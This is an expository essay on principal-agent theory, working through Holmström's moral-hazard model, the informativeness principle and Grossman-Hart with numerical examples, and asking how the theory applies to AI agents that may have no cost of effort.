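# Why moral-hazard models need a cost of effort to predict shirking

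## The hidden-action model and what it means to shirk

In a principal-agent relationship, one party, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal. A worker acts for a firm, a lawyer for a client, a tenant farmer for a landlord. Principals usually delegate because the agent has time or knowledge that they lack, so they can rarely check everything the agent does. Around 1970, economists began to build formal models of how to pay such an agent, and this work is now called agency theory.

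The best-known branch of the theory deals with hidden action, a choice by the agent that the principal cannot observe and so cannot write into a contract. *The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) named effort as the most typical case. The agent dislikes effort, and the principal wants it because it makes a good result more likely. Economists call the resulting incentive problem moral hazard, a term from fire insurance, where a policy can make the owner less careful and even reward arson. In this theory, an agent shirks by choosing less effort than the principal would have required if effort were observable. Shirking in this sense is not a breach of contract, because the contract cannot specify effort.

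*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) describes how users and firms now give complex, open-ended tasks to AI agents whose actions they cannot see. In *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) ask whether clients should pay such agents by performance. Agency theory recommends performance pay for agents that have a cost of effort. Some economists describe AI as having no such cost, in which case the theory's advice may not apply to it.

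### The parts of the model

The principal first offers a contract, which sets the agent's pay for each result that both parties can observe. If the agent accepts, it chooses an action. The action and chance together determine the result, and the principal pays what the contract prescribes. The simplest contract is a flat wage, which does not depend on any measure of performance.

Two constraints limit the principal's choice of contract. The participation constraint requires the contract to be worth at least as much to the agent as its outside option, the best it could get elsewhere. The incentive constraint requires the agent to prefer the intended action, given the contract. The incentive constraint is needed only because the action is hidden. A principal who could see the action would prescribe it and punish anything else.

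*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) defines two benchmarks. The first-best is the best outcome when the principal can observe the action and so may ignore the incentive constraint. The second-best is the best outcome when both the participation and incentive constraints apply. The agency cost is the principal's payoff in the first-best minus the payoff in the second-best.

Attitudes to risk matter as much as attitudes to work. A risk-averse agent prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same average. For example, if its utility is the square root of its pay, an even chance of 400 or nothing gives it an average utility of 10, the same as a sure 100, even though the gamble pays 200 on average. A risk-neutral party cares only about the average. Textbook versions usually pair a risk-averse agent with a risk-neutral principal. In the lecture slides *Moral Hazard*, Goldstein justifies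 this by diversification, since owners can spread their money over many firms, while a manager typically has one job.

### A worked example

The smallest useful case has two levels of effort and two results. Laffont and Martimort (2001) solve it in general in *The Theory of Incentives I*, and the numbers below follow their method.

A project is worth 200 to the principal if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The probability of success is 0.8 if the agent makes an effort and 0.4 otherwise. The agent's utility is the square root of its pay, minus an effort cost of 2 if it makes an effort. (Effort cost, also called disutility of effort, is the utility the agent loses by working harder.) The agent's outside option gives it a utility of 10, the same as a sure wage of 100 with no effort.

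Suppose first that the principal can observe effort. The contract then requires effort and pays a flat wage, because a risk-averse agent would want extra money for bearing risk and the principal has no reason to impose any. The participation constraint requires the square root of the wage, minus 2, to equal 10, so the wage is 12² = 144. The project yields 0.8 × 200 = 160 on average, which leaves the principal a profit of 16. Without effort, the wage would be 100 and the average yield 80, a loss of 20. Effort is therefore the first-best action.

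If the principal cannot observe effort and still pays a wage of 144, the agent gets a utility of 12 − 2 = 10 if it works and 12 if it does not. It therefore shirks, and the principal pays 144 for a project worth 80. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) illustrates the same failure with a gold miner on a fixed wage, who bears the whole cost of working hard and gains nothing from it.

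To get effort, the principal has to pay more after success than after failure. How much more? It is easiest to reckon in utility and convert to money at the end. Write *s* for the square root of pay after success and *f* for the square root of pay after failure. The incentive constraint is

0.8*s* + 0.2*f* − 2 ≥ 0.4*s* + 0.6*f*,

which simplifies to 0.4(*s* − *f*) ≥ 2, or *s* − *f* ≥ 5. Effort raises the chance of success by 0.4, so a prize of 5 units of utility is just enough to repay a cost of 2. The participation constraint is

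0.8*s* + 0.2*f* − 2 ≥ 10,

so the average of *s* and *f*, weighted by their probabilities, must be at least 12.

The principal wants the cheapest pay that meets both conditions. Average pay is 0.8*s*² + 0.2*f*², which equals the square of the weighted average of *s* and *f* plus 0.16 times the square of the gap between them. The constraints allow a weighted average no lower than 12 and a gap no smaller than 5, so the principal chooses exactly those values. That gives *f* = 12 − 0.8 × 5 = 8 and *s* = 13. Pay is the square of these numbers, so the agent earns 64 after failure and 169 after success. Average pay is 0.8 × 169 + 0.2 × 64 = 148, profit falls from 16 to 12, and the agency cost is 4.

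| Effort | Contract | What the agent does | Average pay | Principal's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observable | 144 for working | Works | 144 | 16 |
| Hidden | Flat 144 | Shirks | 144 | −64 |
| Hidden | Flat 100 | Does not work | 100 | −20 |
| Hidden | 169 after success, 64 after failure | Works | 148 | 12 |

The extra 4 in average pay leaves the agent no better off. Its utility is 10 when effort is observable and averages 10 when effort is hidden, because the extra money only compensates it for an income that now depends on luck. This 4 is the whole agency cost, and it appears in the formula for average pay as the term 0.16 × 5². Laffont and Martimort show that this kind of cost rises when results are a noisier guide to effort, and when effort does less to change the odds, because the gap in pay then has to be wider.

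Nobody shirks under the best contract either. As Goldstein stresses, the principal knows exactly what the agent will do, but hidden effort is still a problem because it is expensive to make effort worth the agent's while. Sometimes it is too expensive for the project to go ahead. If success were worth 182 instead of 200, the project would earn 145.6 on average. That covers a wage of 144 but not average pay of 148, so the principal would go ahead only if they could observe effort.

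### Selling the project to the agent

The agency cost in the example depends on the agent's square-root utility as much as on its cost of effort. Suppose instead that the agent is risk-neutral, with an outside option of 100 and an effort cost of 44, both in money. These add up to the earlier wage of 144. The first-best profit is still 16, and effort is still hidden and costly to the agent.

The principal can now sell the project to the agent for 16. The agent keeps whatever the project yields, so it expects 160 − 44 − 16 = 100 if it works and 80 − 16 = 64 if it does not. It therefore works, and earns exactly what it could have earned elsewhere. The principal collects 16 for certain, the full first-best profit, without observing the agent's effort. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) describes moral hazard as an agent working less hard on the principal's project than it would on its own, and after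 the sale the project is the agent's own.

The argument does not depend on these numbers. Carroll (2021) gives a short proof in *Contract Theory*. After a sale, the agent's payoff is the project's surplus (expected output minus the cost of the action) less a fixed price. The price is the same for every action, so the agent picks the action with the largest surplus. The principal sets the price so that the agent gets only the value of its outside option and the principal gets the rest. No contract can do better for the principal, because the two parties cannot share more than the largest surplus and the agent will not accept less than its outside option.

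Harris and Raviv (1979), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information*, proved the stronger result that when the agent is risk-neutral, even a contract that depends on the action itself does no better than letting the agent keep the output minus a fixed sum. Arrow illustrates this with a landlord who charges a tenant farmer a fixed rent and lets the tenant keep the harvest.

Most employment looks nothing like this, partly because people are risk-averse. The original agent, with its square-root utility, would refuse the project even as a gift, because working on it would bring an average utility of 0.8 × √200 − 2, or about 9.3, and the outside option is worth 10. Arrow points out that everyone is averse to large enough risks, so the solution fails once the stakes are large compared with the agent's wealth. The president of a large corporation, for example, cannot personally absorb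 its swings in income.

The other reason is limited liability, a floor on pay that stops the principal from fining the agent for bad results. If the principal sells the project to the agent for 16, the agent loses 16 when it fails, which a floor at zero would forbid. The principal can still reach the first-best in this case by paying 166 after success and 56 after failure. This pay also averages 144, and effort raises the chance of success by 0.4, so the gap of 110 is just enough to cover the effort cost of 44.

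The floor on pay raises the principal's costs when the agent's outside option is low. If the outside option falls to zero and nothing else changes, the principal would pay 44 and keep 116 with observable effort. With hidden effort, the gap must still be 110, and since pay after failure cannot go below zero, pay after success must be at least 110. Average pay is then 88, twice what was needed to make the agent accept the job. Economists call the excess of 44 a rent. The principal keeps 72, less than the 80 it would get by paying nothing and accepting no effort. It therefore pays nothing, and this time the agent shirks, although the two parties together would gain from effort. Laffont and Martimort prove the general result that, with limited liability, the principal induces high effort less often than it would if effort were observable.

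### Hidden action, limited risk-bearing and a conflict of interest

Moral hazard thus requires a hidden action, a limit on the risk or loss the agent can bear, and a difference in what the two parties want. An agent's dislike of work is not enough by itself. The sale shows what happens when the agent can bear any risk.

An unobserved action counts as hidden only if the principal can't infer it from the result. Arrow's condition is therefore that the agent's action must affect the result without completely determining it. Even when the result is partly random, the first-best may still be achievable. Suppose that effort in the example made success certain. The principal could then pay 144 after success and nothing after failure. An agent that works would get a utility of 10 for sure, while one that shirks would get 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 on average. This restores the first-best without anyone observing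 effort, because a failure now proves that the agent shirked. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) lists this among the cases in which the conflict between risk and incentives disappears.

Economists have a body of theory in which people want the same thing. Laffont and Martimort recall the theory of teams, which Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner set out in 1972. The members of a team know different things but share one objective. They still have to work out who should do what on whose information, but no one has to be paid to pursue that objective.

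The example behaves the same way if the agent likes the work, so that effort adds 1 to its utility instead of subtracting 2. The action is still hidden and the agent is still risk-averse. A flat wage of 81 now gives the agent a utility of 9 + 1 = 10 if it works and 9 if it does not, so it accepts the job and works. The principal could not have paid less even with full observation. In describing the subject, Carroll says that a hidden-action model is interesting only if the agent, without incentives, would choose a different action from the one the principal wants.

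That difference usually comes from the cost of effort, though economists use the word "effort" loosely. Holmström warns in the Nobel lecture against taking it literally, and in Carroll's model the cost may be money the agent has to spend or the monetary equivalent of its displeasure. Hart and Holmstrom, in *The theory of contracts*, mention managers who use their expertise to pursue social status or a better career, a conflict of interest that doesn't involve laziness. Still, the papers that founded the theory attribute the conflict to the cost of effort. Harris and Raviv trace the incentive problem to the action causing disutility for the agent but not for the principal. Holmstrom subtracts a cost of action from the agent's utility of wealth and remarks that this cost "creates an inherent difference in objectives" between the two.

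## Where Holmström's 1979 result uses the cost of effort

In the 1979 model, the second-best falls short of the first-best only because the cost of effort creates a conflict of interest.

### The incentive constraint and the pay rule

The agent chooses an action *a*, which Holmstrom also calls effort, and a result *x* follows, measured in money. For each action, the possible results have a probability density *f*(*x*, *a*), and more effort shifts probability towards better results. The contract pays the agent *s*(*x*) and leaves the principal *x* − *s*(*x*). The agent's utility is

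*U*(*w*) − *V*(*a*),

where *w* is its pay and *V*(*a*) is the effort cost. *U* rises with pay at a falling rate, which makes the agent risk-averse. *V*′(*a*), the cost of a little more effort, is positive by assumption.

The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. At that action, a little more effort must bring exactly as much extra utility from pay as it costs:

∫ *U*(*s*(*x*)) *f*ₐ(*x*, *a*) d*x* = *V*′(*a*).

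Here *f*ₐ is the rate at which the density at *x* changes as effort rises. It is positive for results that effort makes more likely and negative for those it makes less likely. The total probability is always one, so the increases and decreases cancel and *f*ₐ integrates to zero. Under a flat wage, *U*(*s*(*x*)) is constant, so the left side of the equation is also zero. A flat wage can therefore satisfy the equation only if *V*′(*a*) is zero.

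The principal, whose utility function is *G*, looks for the best contract that satisfies this equation and the participation constraint. Holmstrom solves the problem separately for each result. Suppose the principal pays slightly more after some result *x*. This costs the principal *G*′*f* in expected utility and gives the agent *U*′*f*, which makes the job more attractive. It also changes the agent's incentive to work by *U*′*f*ₐ. Let λ be what the principal would gain if the participation constraint were looser by one unit, and μ the same for the incentive constraint. (Mathematicians call such numbers multipliers.) Under the best contract the cost of the extra pay equals its benefit, so *G*′*f* = λ*U*′*f* + μ*U*′*f*ₐ. Dividing by *U*′*f* gives the pay rule:

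*G*′(*x* − *s*(*x*)) / *U*′(*s*(*x*)) = λ + μ *f*ₐ(*x*, *a*) / *f*(*x*, *a*).

If the principal is risk-neutral, *G*′ is 1 and the left side is 1/*U*′, the money it takes to give the agent one more unit of utility. That amount rises with pay, so a larger right side means higher pay.

On the right, λ sets the general level of pay. The likelihood ratio, *f*ₐ/*f*, is the proportional change in the probability of a result when effort rises a little. A positive ratio is evidence of higher effort, and a negative ratio is evidence of lower effort. The multiplier μ determines how strongly pay depends on this ratio. If μ is zero, the ratio of marginal utilities is the same after every result. Stole (1993), in *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts*, calls this condition the Borch rule. It describes how two people would divide an uncertain sum if risk were their only concern, and with a risk-neutral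 principal it gives a flat wage.

In the project worth 200, effort has only two levels, so the likelihood ratio is 1 minus the ratio of the result's probability without effort to its probability with effort. That is 1 − 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for success and 1 − 0.6/0.2 = −2 for failure. The agent's utility is the square root of its pay, so 1/*U*′ is twice that square root, which is 26 for the pay of 169 after success and 16 for the pay of 64 after failure. The pay rule then requires λ + 0.5μ = 26 and λ − 2μ = 16, so λ is 24 and μ is 4. With the same λ and a μ of zero, pay would be 12² = 144, the first-best wage. Failure is much stronger evidence of shirking than success is of effort, so pay falls 80 below this wage after failure but rises only 25 above it after success.

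In his Nobel lecture, Holmström finds this resemblance to statistical inference surprising. The principal already knows that the agent will work under the contract, yet the best pay scheme looks as though the principal were using the result to infer whether the agent worked.

### Why μ is positive

The paper's first proposition is that μ is positive if *V*′ is positive and effort improves the distribution of results. This means the principal would like the agent to work harder, even under the second-best contract.

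Georgiadis, in *Module 5*, a set of lecture notes, gives a short proof for a risk-neutral principal that makes the role of *V*′ easy to see. Let *ŵ* be the flat wage that the pay rule would prescribe if μ were zero. Since *f*ₐ integrates to zero, subtracting the constant *U*(*ŵ*) leaves the incentive constraint unchanged:

∫ [*U*(*s*(*x*)) − *U*(*ŵ*)] *f*ₐ(*x*, *a*) d*x* = *V*′(*a*).

If μ were negative, the agent would earn less than *ŵ* after good news and more than *ŵ* after bad news. The bracket and *f*ₐ would then always have opposite signs, and the integral would be negative. If μ were zero, the agent would always earn *ŵ* and the integral would be zero. But the integral must equal *V*′(*a*), which is positive, so μ must be positive.

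The same equation also implies the converse. The integral has the same sign as μ, so if *V*′(*a*) is zero, μ must be zero too. The multiplier is therefore positive exactly when the agent's marginal cost of effort is positive.

Holmstrom proves the proposition by a different route, in which *V*′ is harder to spot. The proof starts from the principal's choice of which action to aim for:

∫ *G*(*x* − *s*(*x*)) *f*ₐ d*x* + μ [∫ *U*(*s*(*x*)) *f*ₐₐ d*x* − *V*″(*a*)] = 0.

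The first term is the principal's gain from a little more effort. The bracket is the curvature of the agent's expected utility at the chosen action, and it is negative because that action is a maximum. If μ were zero or negative, the principal's share would rise with the result at least as favourably as under pure risk sharing, so the first term would be positive and the equation could not hold.

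This argument uses *V*′, the marginal cost of effort, only through the assumption that the best action lies strictly between the lowest and the highest possible. If effort were free, the principal would always want more and the agent would have no reason to refuse, so the best action would be the highest one available, where the equation need not hold. Holmström concedes in a footnote that the complexity of the equations obscures the role of *V*.

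The proposition implies that the second-best is strictly worse than the first-best, because pay varies with the likelihood ratio and the principal has to compensate the agent for the resulting risk.

One weakness of the derivation is that it replaces the full incentive constraint with an equation about small changes in effort. A contract could satisfy this equation even though the agent would prefer a very different level of effort, such as none. The 1979 paper left open when this shortcut, known as the first-order approach, is valid. Azevedo and Wolff (2025), in *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard*, prove that under fairly general conditions it works once the agent's outside option is good enough. When the outside option is poor, the contract may pay nothing until results are quite good, and the agent may prefer to give up. In their main example, this happens at an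 outside wage of −$1,000 but at none of the positive wages they plot.

The conclusion that hidden effort causes a loss relative to the first-best doesn't depend on the shortcut, at least when the principal is risk-neutral. The first-best then requires a flat wage, and an agent on a flat wage chooses the action with the lowest effort cost. If the principal wants any other action, the first-best can't be achieved.

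A positive *V*′ does not guarantee a large agency cost. Stole sketches a theorem by James Mirrlees, who worked on the same problem in the 1970s, that shows this when results are normally distributed. The principal pays the first-best wage unless the result falls below some very low cutoff, and then imposes a severe punishment. A result that bad is overwhelming evidence of slacking, so the threat makes the agent work, and an agent who works is almost never punished. By lowering the cutoff and increasing the punishment, the principal can get as close to the first-best as they like, even though effort is hidden and costly. The scheme needs unlimited punishments, which the 1979 paper rules out by setting a floor on pay. Holmström later called the example extremely unrealistic.

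### Setting the cost to zero

If effort costs the agent nothing up to some limit and the principal is risk-neutral, a flat wage satisfies the incentive constraint, because both sides of the equation are zero. It also satisfies the full constraint, because the agent gets the same utility from every action within the limit. Doubts about the first-order approach therefore do not matter here, since the agent cannot gain by switching to a distant action. The principal sets the wage just high enough to match the agent's outside option, μ is zero, and the agent bears no risk. Holmström assumes that an indifferent agent takes the action the principal prefers, so the outcome is first-best.

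If the principal is risk-averse, optimal risk sharing gives each party a share that rises with the result, so the principal and an agent with no cost of effort both strictly prefer the most productive action. Pay varies with results only to spread risk, though an outsider who saw the contract might take it for an incentive scheme.

In footnote 13 of the 1979 paper, Holmstrom writes that "*V*′ > 0 is essential" to the result that the second-best is worse than the first-best. He then describes an extreme case in which *V*′ is zero up to some level of effort and infinite beyond it. The first-best effort is exactly that level, the agent will choose it under an optimal risk-sharing rule, and the principal loses nothing by being unable to observe it.

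Such an agent can still run out of capacity, but it has no reason to stop before its limit. In the footnote, Holmström treats this case as the end point of a tendency. He expects μ and the loss to be smaller when *V*″ is larger, meaning that the cost of further effort rises more steeply. The equation for the principal's choice of action suggests why, since μ equals the principal's gain from a little more effort divided by the curvature of the agent's expected utility, and *V*″ adds to that curvature.

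Holmström kept the qualification in his Nobel lecture, where the agent finds its service costly "at least beyond some base level". Performance pay is needed only above that level. In the lecture's two-action version, a fixed payment is the best way to get the agent to take the low-cost action, and Holmström sets that case aside as uninteresting.

Even without a cost of effort, a principal and an agent can disagree about how much risk to take. Harris and Raviv contrast their model with earlier ones by Robert Wilson, Stephen Ross and Hayne Leland, in which the action affects the agent only through its pay. In those models, the disagreement arises because the two parties share the proceeds and have different attitudes to risk. For some utility functions, a suitable division of the proceeds aligns their preferences without monitoring. A flat wage also prevents the disagreement, since the agent's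 income no longer depends on the risks it takes with the principal's money.

### The value of signals about effort

A principal can often observe more than the final result, such as a supervisor's report on the agent or a rival's sales, which may show whether the market was good. According to the informativeness principle, which Holmström and Steven Shavell proved independently, such a signal improves the contract if and only if it adds information about the agent's action beyond what the result provides.

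A signal *y* adds nothing if the joint density of *x* and *y* factors into *g*(*x*, *y*) *h*(*x*, *a*), so that the action *a* affects only the factor without *y*. The likelihood ratio then doesn't depend on *y*. Otherwise the signal is useful, however noisy. Holmström concludes that even the most casual supervision can benefit both parties, provided it costs nothing.

The proof starts from the best contract that ignores the signal. Fix a result *x*, and suppose that one group of signal values, *Y*, is better news about effort than the rest. The principal pays the agent a small amount δ more when the signal falls in *Y* and correspondingly less when it does not, so that average pay after *x* stays the same. The agent hardly minds, because even a risk-averse person is almost neutral towards a very small gamble. It does, however, have a stronger incentive to work. The principal's gain is

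μ × *U*′(*s*(*x*)) × δ × *f*(*x*, *Y*) × (likelihood ratio in *Y* − likelihood ratio outside *Y*).

The terms after μ are all positive, so the proof also requires μ to be positive, which follows from the first proposition. If effort is free, μ is zero and the gain disappears, leaving only the gamble, for which a risk-averse agent would want compensation. Even a perfectly accurate signal about effort is then worth nothing to the principal.

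Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2019), in *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach*, confirm this without the shortcut of checking only small changes in effort. If a constant wage that just satisfies the participation constraint also satisfies every incentive constraint, no signal has value. Otherwise, a signal that helps to distinguish the desired action from every alternative is valuable except in knife-edge cases.

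They also describe a manager who can invest in a sound project, shirk, or spend the firm's money on a "pie-in-the-sky" project that suits the manager's own research interests. A record of the manager's hours in the office helps detect shirking. If the manager is tempted by the pet project instead, that record has no value, but an audit of where the money went does. What a principal should monitor therefore depends on what the agent is tempted to do. If effort costs the agent nothing, the principal has no reason to pay for evidence about effort, but may have other reasons for an audit.

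Holmström applies the pay rule to accident insurance, where the agent is the policyholder and effort means taking precautions. Suppose that precautions make an accident less likely but do not affect the damage if one happens. An accident then suggests that the policyholder took too few precautions, but the size of the loss adds no information about them. A risk-neutral insurer should therefore charge a fixed deductible and cover the rest, however large the loss. If precautions cost the policyholder nothing, this argument for a deductible fails, and the insurer should cover the whole loss. Deductibles could still exist for another reason, since Kenneth Arrow had already derived them without moral hazard, for instance where the insurer adds a margin to the premium.

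### The machine repairman

The 1979 paper illustrates the pay rule with a machine repairman. Effort *a* is the average time the machine will run before it breaks down. The running time *x* follows an exponential distribution with mean *a* and density (1/*a*)e^(−*x*/*a*). The risk-neutral principal earns 1 for each unit of time the machine runs, and the repairman's utility from pay is 2√*w*. Holmström sets the effort cost at *a*². Writing it as *ka*² allows the cost to be lowered by reducing *k*, without changing the rest of the example.

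With this utility function, 1/*U*′ is √*w*. The likelihood ratio of the exponential distribution is (*x* − *a*)/*a*², as Azevedo and Wolff list it, so the pay rule becomes

√*s*(*x*) = λ + μ(*x* − *a*)/*a*².

To find μ, suppose the principal designs the contract for effort *a* and the repairman chooses *a*′ instead. The machine then runs for *a*′ on average, and the repairman's expected utility is

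2λ + 2μ(*a*′ − *a*)/*a*² − *ka*′².

This is a straight line minus a parabola, so it has a single peak, where 2μ/*a*² = 2*ka*′. The contract must put the peak at *a*′ = *a*, which requires μ = *ka*³. The first-order approach is safe in this example because there is no second peak.

Pay is the square of λ + μ(*x* − *a*)/*a*². The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance. Here the average is λ, and since an exponential distribution with mean *a* has variance *a*², the variance is μ²/*a*². Substituting μ = *ka*³ gives

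average pay = λ² + *k*²*a*⁴.

If the principal could observe effort, a flat wage of λ² would be enough. The value of λ is the same in both cases because the participation constraint requires 2λ − *ka*² to equal the outside option. Hiding the action therefore adds *k*²*a*⁴ to expected pay.

With *k* = 1 this reproduces the solution in the paper. Holmstrom sets λ at ½ and compares welfare, defined as the principal's expected profit plus λ times the repairman's expected utility. With observable effort, welfare is *a* + λ² − λ*a*², which reaches its maximum of ¾ at *a* = 1. With hidden effort, the principal also has to pay the extra *a*⁴, so the best effort solves 4*a*³ + 2λ*a* = 1. This gives *a* = ½ and welfare of 9/16. The principal then pays the repairman (¼ + *x*/2)², which is 1/16 if the machine breaks down at once and rises without limit as *x* increases, whereas the first-best wage is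 a flat ¼.

This comparison holds λ fixed, so the repairman's utility rises from 0 in the first-best to ¾ in the second-best. If the outside option is instead ¾ in both cases, first-best effort is about 0.76, and the principal's profit falls from about 0.32 to 0.19 when effort is hidden. The agency cost is about 0.13.

As the cost of effort falls, the principal wants more effort. If effort cost nothing, no level would be best, because a longer-running machine is always worth more. The example therefore needs a cap. Suppose even the best maintenance cannot keep the machine running for more than 1 on average, and the outside option is still ¾. To get effort of 1, the principal must pay as follows.

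| *k* | Flat wage if effort is observable | Extra pay if effort is hidden | Average pay if effort is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.391 | 0.25 | 0.641 |
| 0.1 | 0.181 | 0.01 | 0.191 |
| 0 | 0.141 | 0 | 0.141 |

The flat wage falls because the repairman needs less compensation for the work itself. The extra pay falls much faster because it depends on the square of the cost; when *k* drops to a fifth, the extra pay drops to a twenty-fifth. At *k* = 0.5, if effort were hidden, the principal would profit more from inducing effort of about 0.82 than effort of 1, and the agency cost would fall from 0.25 to about 0.20. At *k* = 0.1, inducing effort of 1 is worth the extra 0.01. At *k* = 0, the repairman has the cost function from footnote 13, where effort is free up to a limit and impossible beyond it, and a flat wage of 9/64 achieves the first-best.

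The paper extends the example with a second component that can also stop the machine but is outside the repairman's influence. Suppose this component has an average lifetime of 1, the same as the part the repairman maintains when he works at full effort. The principal sees when the machine stops. If the principal can also learn which component failed, the best contract pays the repairman more for the same running time when it was the second one.

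For this utility function, the extra pay is *k*²*a*² divided by the variance of the likelihood ratio, and better information raises that variance. At full effort, the variance is ¼ if the principal knows only the running time, so the extra pay is 4*k*². If the principal also knows which component failed, the variance is ½ and the extra pay is 2*k*². At *k* = 0.1, knowing which component failed reduces the extra pay from 0.04 to 0.02, so the principal should be willing to spend up to 0.02 to find out. At *k* = 0, the extra pay is zero either way, and the principal has no reason to spend anything on finding out.

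## Why a flat wage buys the cheapest action, and what happens as the cost falls to zero

Holmström's 1979 pay rule relies on the first-order approach, which checks only small changes in effort. Grossman and Hart's *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem* (1983) offered a method that handles the full incentive constraint. The method calculates separately what the principal must pay to induce each action, which makes it easy to see how much the effort cost adds to that payment.

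### A price for each action

A contract implements an action if the agent accepts the contract and then prefers that action to every other. For each action, the principal finds the contract that implements it for the lowest average pay. The principal then picks the action that yields the most profit after subtracting that pay.

The first step is easier to solve in terms of utility than money. Suppose the principal chooses how much utility the agent gets from its pay after each result, and works out the pay afterwards. The agent's expected utility is then a weighted average of these utilities minus the effort cost, so the participation constraint and the incentive constraint for each alternative action are all linear. A risk-averse agent needs more and more money for each further unit of utility, so average pay is a convex function of the utilities the principal chooses. Minimizing average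 pay is therefore a convex programming problem, which has no false minimum where a search could get stuck. As Grossman and Hart point out, this works if the agent's utility splits into a part that depends on pay and a part that depends on the action.

The project worth 200 illustrates both steps if the agent can also choose a middle level of effort. Doing nothing gives a 0.4 probability of success, half effort raises it to 0.6 at a cost of 0.5, and full effort raises it to 0.8 at a cost of 2. As before, the agent's utility from pay is the square root of the pay, and its outside option is worth 10.

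To get half effort, the principal needs a gap in utility between success and failure of at least 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, or the agent will do nothing, and at most 1.5/0.2 = 7.5, or the agent will make full effort. The cheapest choice is 2.5, with pay of 132.25 after success and 81 after failure. For full effort, a gap of 5 is enough to make the agent prefer it to doing nothing, but it takes a gap of 7.5 to make the agent prefer it to half effort. Pay is then 182.25 after success and 36 after failure.

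| Action | Average yield | Wage if observable | Average pay if hidden | Profit if observable | Profit if hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 100 | 100 | −20 | −20 |
| Half effort | 120 | 110.25 | 111.75 | 9.75 | 8.25 |
| Full effort | 160 | 144 | 153 | 16 | 7 |

A principal who can observe the action asks for full effort and earns 16, while one who can't observe it does better asking for half that effort and earns 8.25. The agency cost is the difference, 7.75. Only 1.5 of this is extra pay to compensate the agent for risk, and the other 6.25 is profit the principal gives up by asking for less effort.

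Inducing full effort costs the principal 148 when the agent cannot choose half effort. Adding that choice raises the cost to 153, even though an agent on the 153 contract never takes it.

Some actions have no price because no contract can induce them. If half an effort cost the agent 1.2 instead of 0.5, the gap would have to be at least 6 to rule out doing nothing and at most 4 to rule out full effort. Carroll uses the same two steps for a risk-neutral agent with a floor on its pay, and gives such an action a payoff of minus infinity so that the second step never selects it.

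### Why the least-cost action needs no incentive

In the first row of the table, the price is 100 whether or not the principal can observe the agent. Observability doesn't change the price of any least-cost action, meaning an action the agent would choose if pay were flat.

To prove it, let *a*₀ be an action whose effort cost *V*(*a*₀) is no higher than that of any other, and let *ū* be the utility of the outside option. The principal offers a flat wage *w*₀, chosen so that *U*(*w*₀) = *ū* + *V*(*a*₀). An agent that accepts and takes some action *a* gets

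*U*(*w*₀) − *V*(*a*) = *ū* + *V*(*a*₀) − *V*(*a*) ≤ *ū*.

The two sides are equal when the agent takes *a*₀. Both constraints therefore hold, because no other action makes the agent better off and *a*₀ gives it exactly what it could get elsewhere.

No other contract for *a*₀ is cheaper on average, even if the principal can observe the action. The participation constraint requires pay to give the agent an expected utility of at least *ū* + *V*(*a*₀). A variable wage that meets this requirement costs more on average than a flat wage if the agent is risk-averse, and at least as much if the agent is risk-neutral. The flat wage *w*₀ is therefore the first-best cost of the action.

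Suppose that effort has no cost, so that *V* is the same for every action. Every action is then a least-cost action, and the wage *w*₀ implements any of them at its first-best cost. Hiding the action therefore doesn't change the implementation costs found in the first step, so the principal chooses the same action in the second step and the agency cost is zero.

The proof does not use the probabilities of the results. It holds no matter how risk-averse the agent is, how many actions it has, or how little the result reveals about which one it chose. Stole calls the case trivial and notes that the first-order approach needs a small correction here. The agent cannot go below the lowest action, so its marginal utility from effort need not be zero there. The first-order condition therefore becomes an inequality, and its multiplier is zero.

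Moral hazard depends only on the difference in effort cost between actions, not on how much the agent dislikes the job overall. If the job were equally unpleasant whether or not the agent took care, with a cost of 2 either way, the principal would have to pay 144 to fill it. But that wage could be flat, and the agent would still have no reason to be careless.

The least-cost action need not be idleness. In *Lecture Slides*, Holmstrom (2016) notes that the effort cost may be U-shaped, so that agents want to work up to some point and dislike it only beyond that. Under a flat wage, the agent then chooses the effort at the bottom of the U. Holmstrom complains that too many papers call these models irrelevant because the models assume that people dislike working. If the principal wants more effort than the agent would choose unprompted, the incentive problem at the margin is the same.

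Georgiadis notes that the first-best can be attained with a hidden action when the first-best action is also the least-cost one. It can also be attained when the principal sells the project to a risk-neutral agent, or when some results prove that the agent shirked. Holmstrom adds the case where the principal can observe luck and so can work out the agent's effort from the result.

The proof also explains why agency theory predicts too little effort rather than too much. In the lecture slides *Game Theory*, Dean (2017) considers a principal who wants an action other than the cheapest. Suppose that only actions more costly to the agent affected the price of getting the target action. Removing all the cheaper actions would then leave the best contract unchanged. But the target would now be the cheapest action left, so that contract would be a flat wage, and the agent would take a cheaper action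 once those were available again. At least one cheaper action must therefore affect the price. In the table, half an effort affects the price of full effort.

### As effort becomes cheaper

A tiny effort cost does not bring back a large agency cost, as the two-action version of the project shows. The result for an agent with no effort cost is therefore useful beyond that extreme case.

Let effort cost *c* instead of 2. The participation constraint sets the average utility from pay at 10 + *c*. Effort raises the probability of success by 0.4, so the gap in utility between success and failure must be *c*/0.4 = 2.5*c*. The square root of pay is then 10 + 1.5*c* after success and 10 − *c* after failure. By the same formula as before, average pay is

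(10 + *c*)² + 0.16 × (2.5*c*)² = (10 + *c*)² + *c*².

The first term is the flat wage that a principal who could observe effort would pay. The agency cost is *c*².

| Effort cost *c* | Pay after success | Pay after failure | First-best wage | Average pay if hidden | Agency cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 169 | 64 | 144 | 148 | 4 |
| 1 | 132.25 | 81 | 121 | 122 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 103.02 | 98.01 | 102.01 | 102.02 | 0.01 |
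| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The first-best wage includes 20*c* + *c*² to compensate the agent for effort. For small *c*, this compensation is roughly proportional to the effort cost, while the agency cost depends on its square. At *c* = 0.1, the principal pays 2.01 to compensate the agent for effort and only 0.01 more because effort is hidden. The agency cost depends on the square because the gap in pay has to be proportional to *c*, and the premium a risk-averse agent requires for bearing a small risk rises with the square of that risk.

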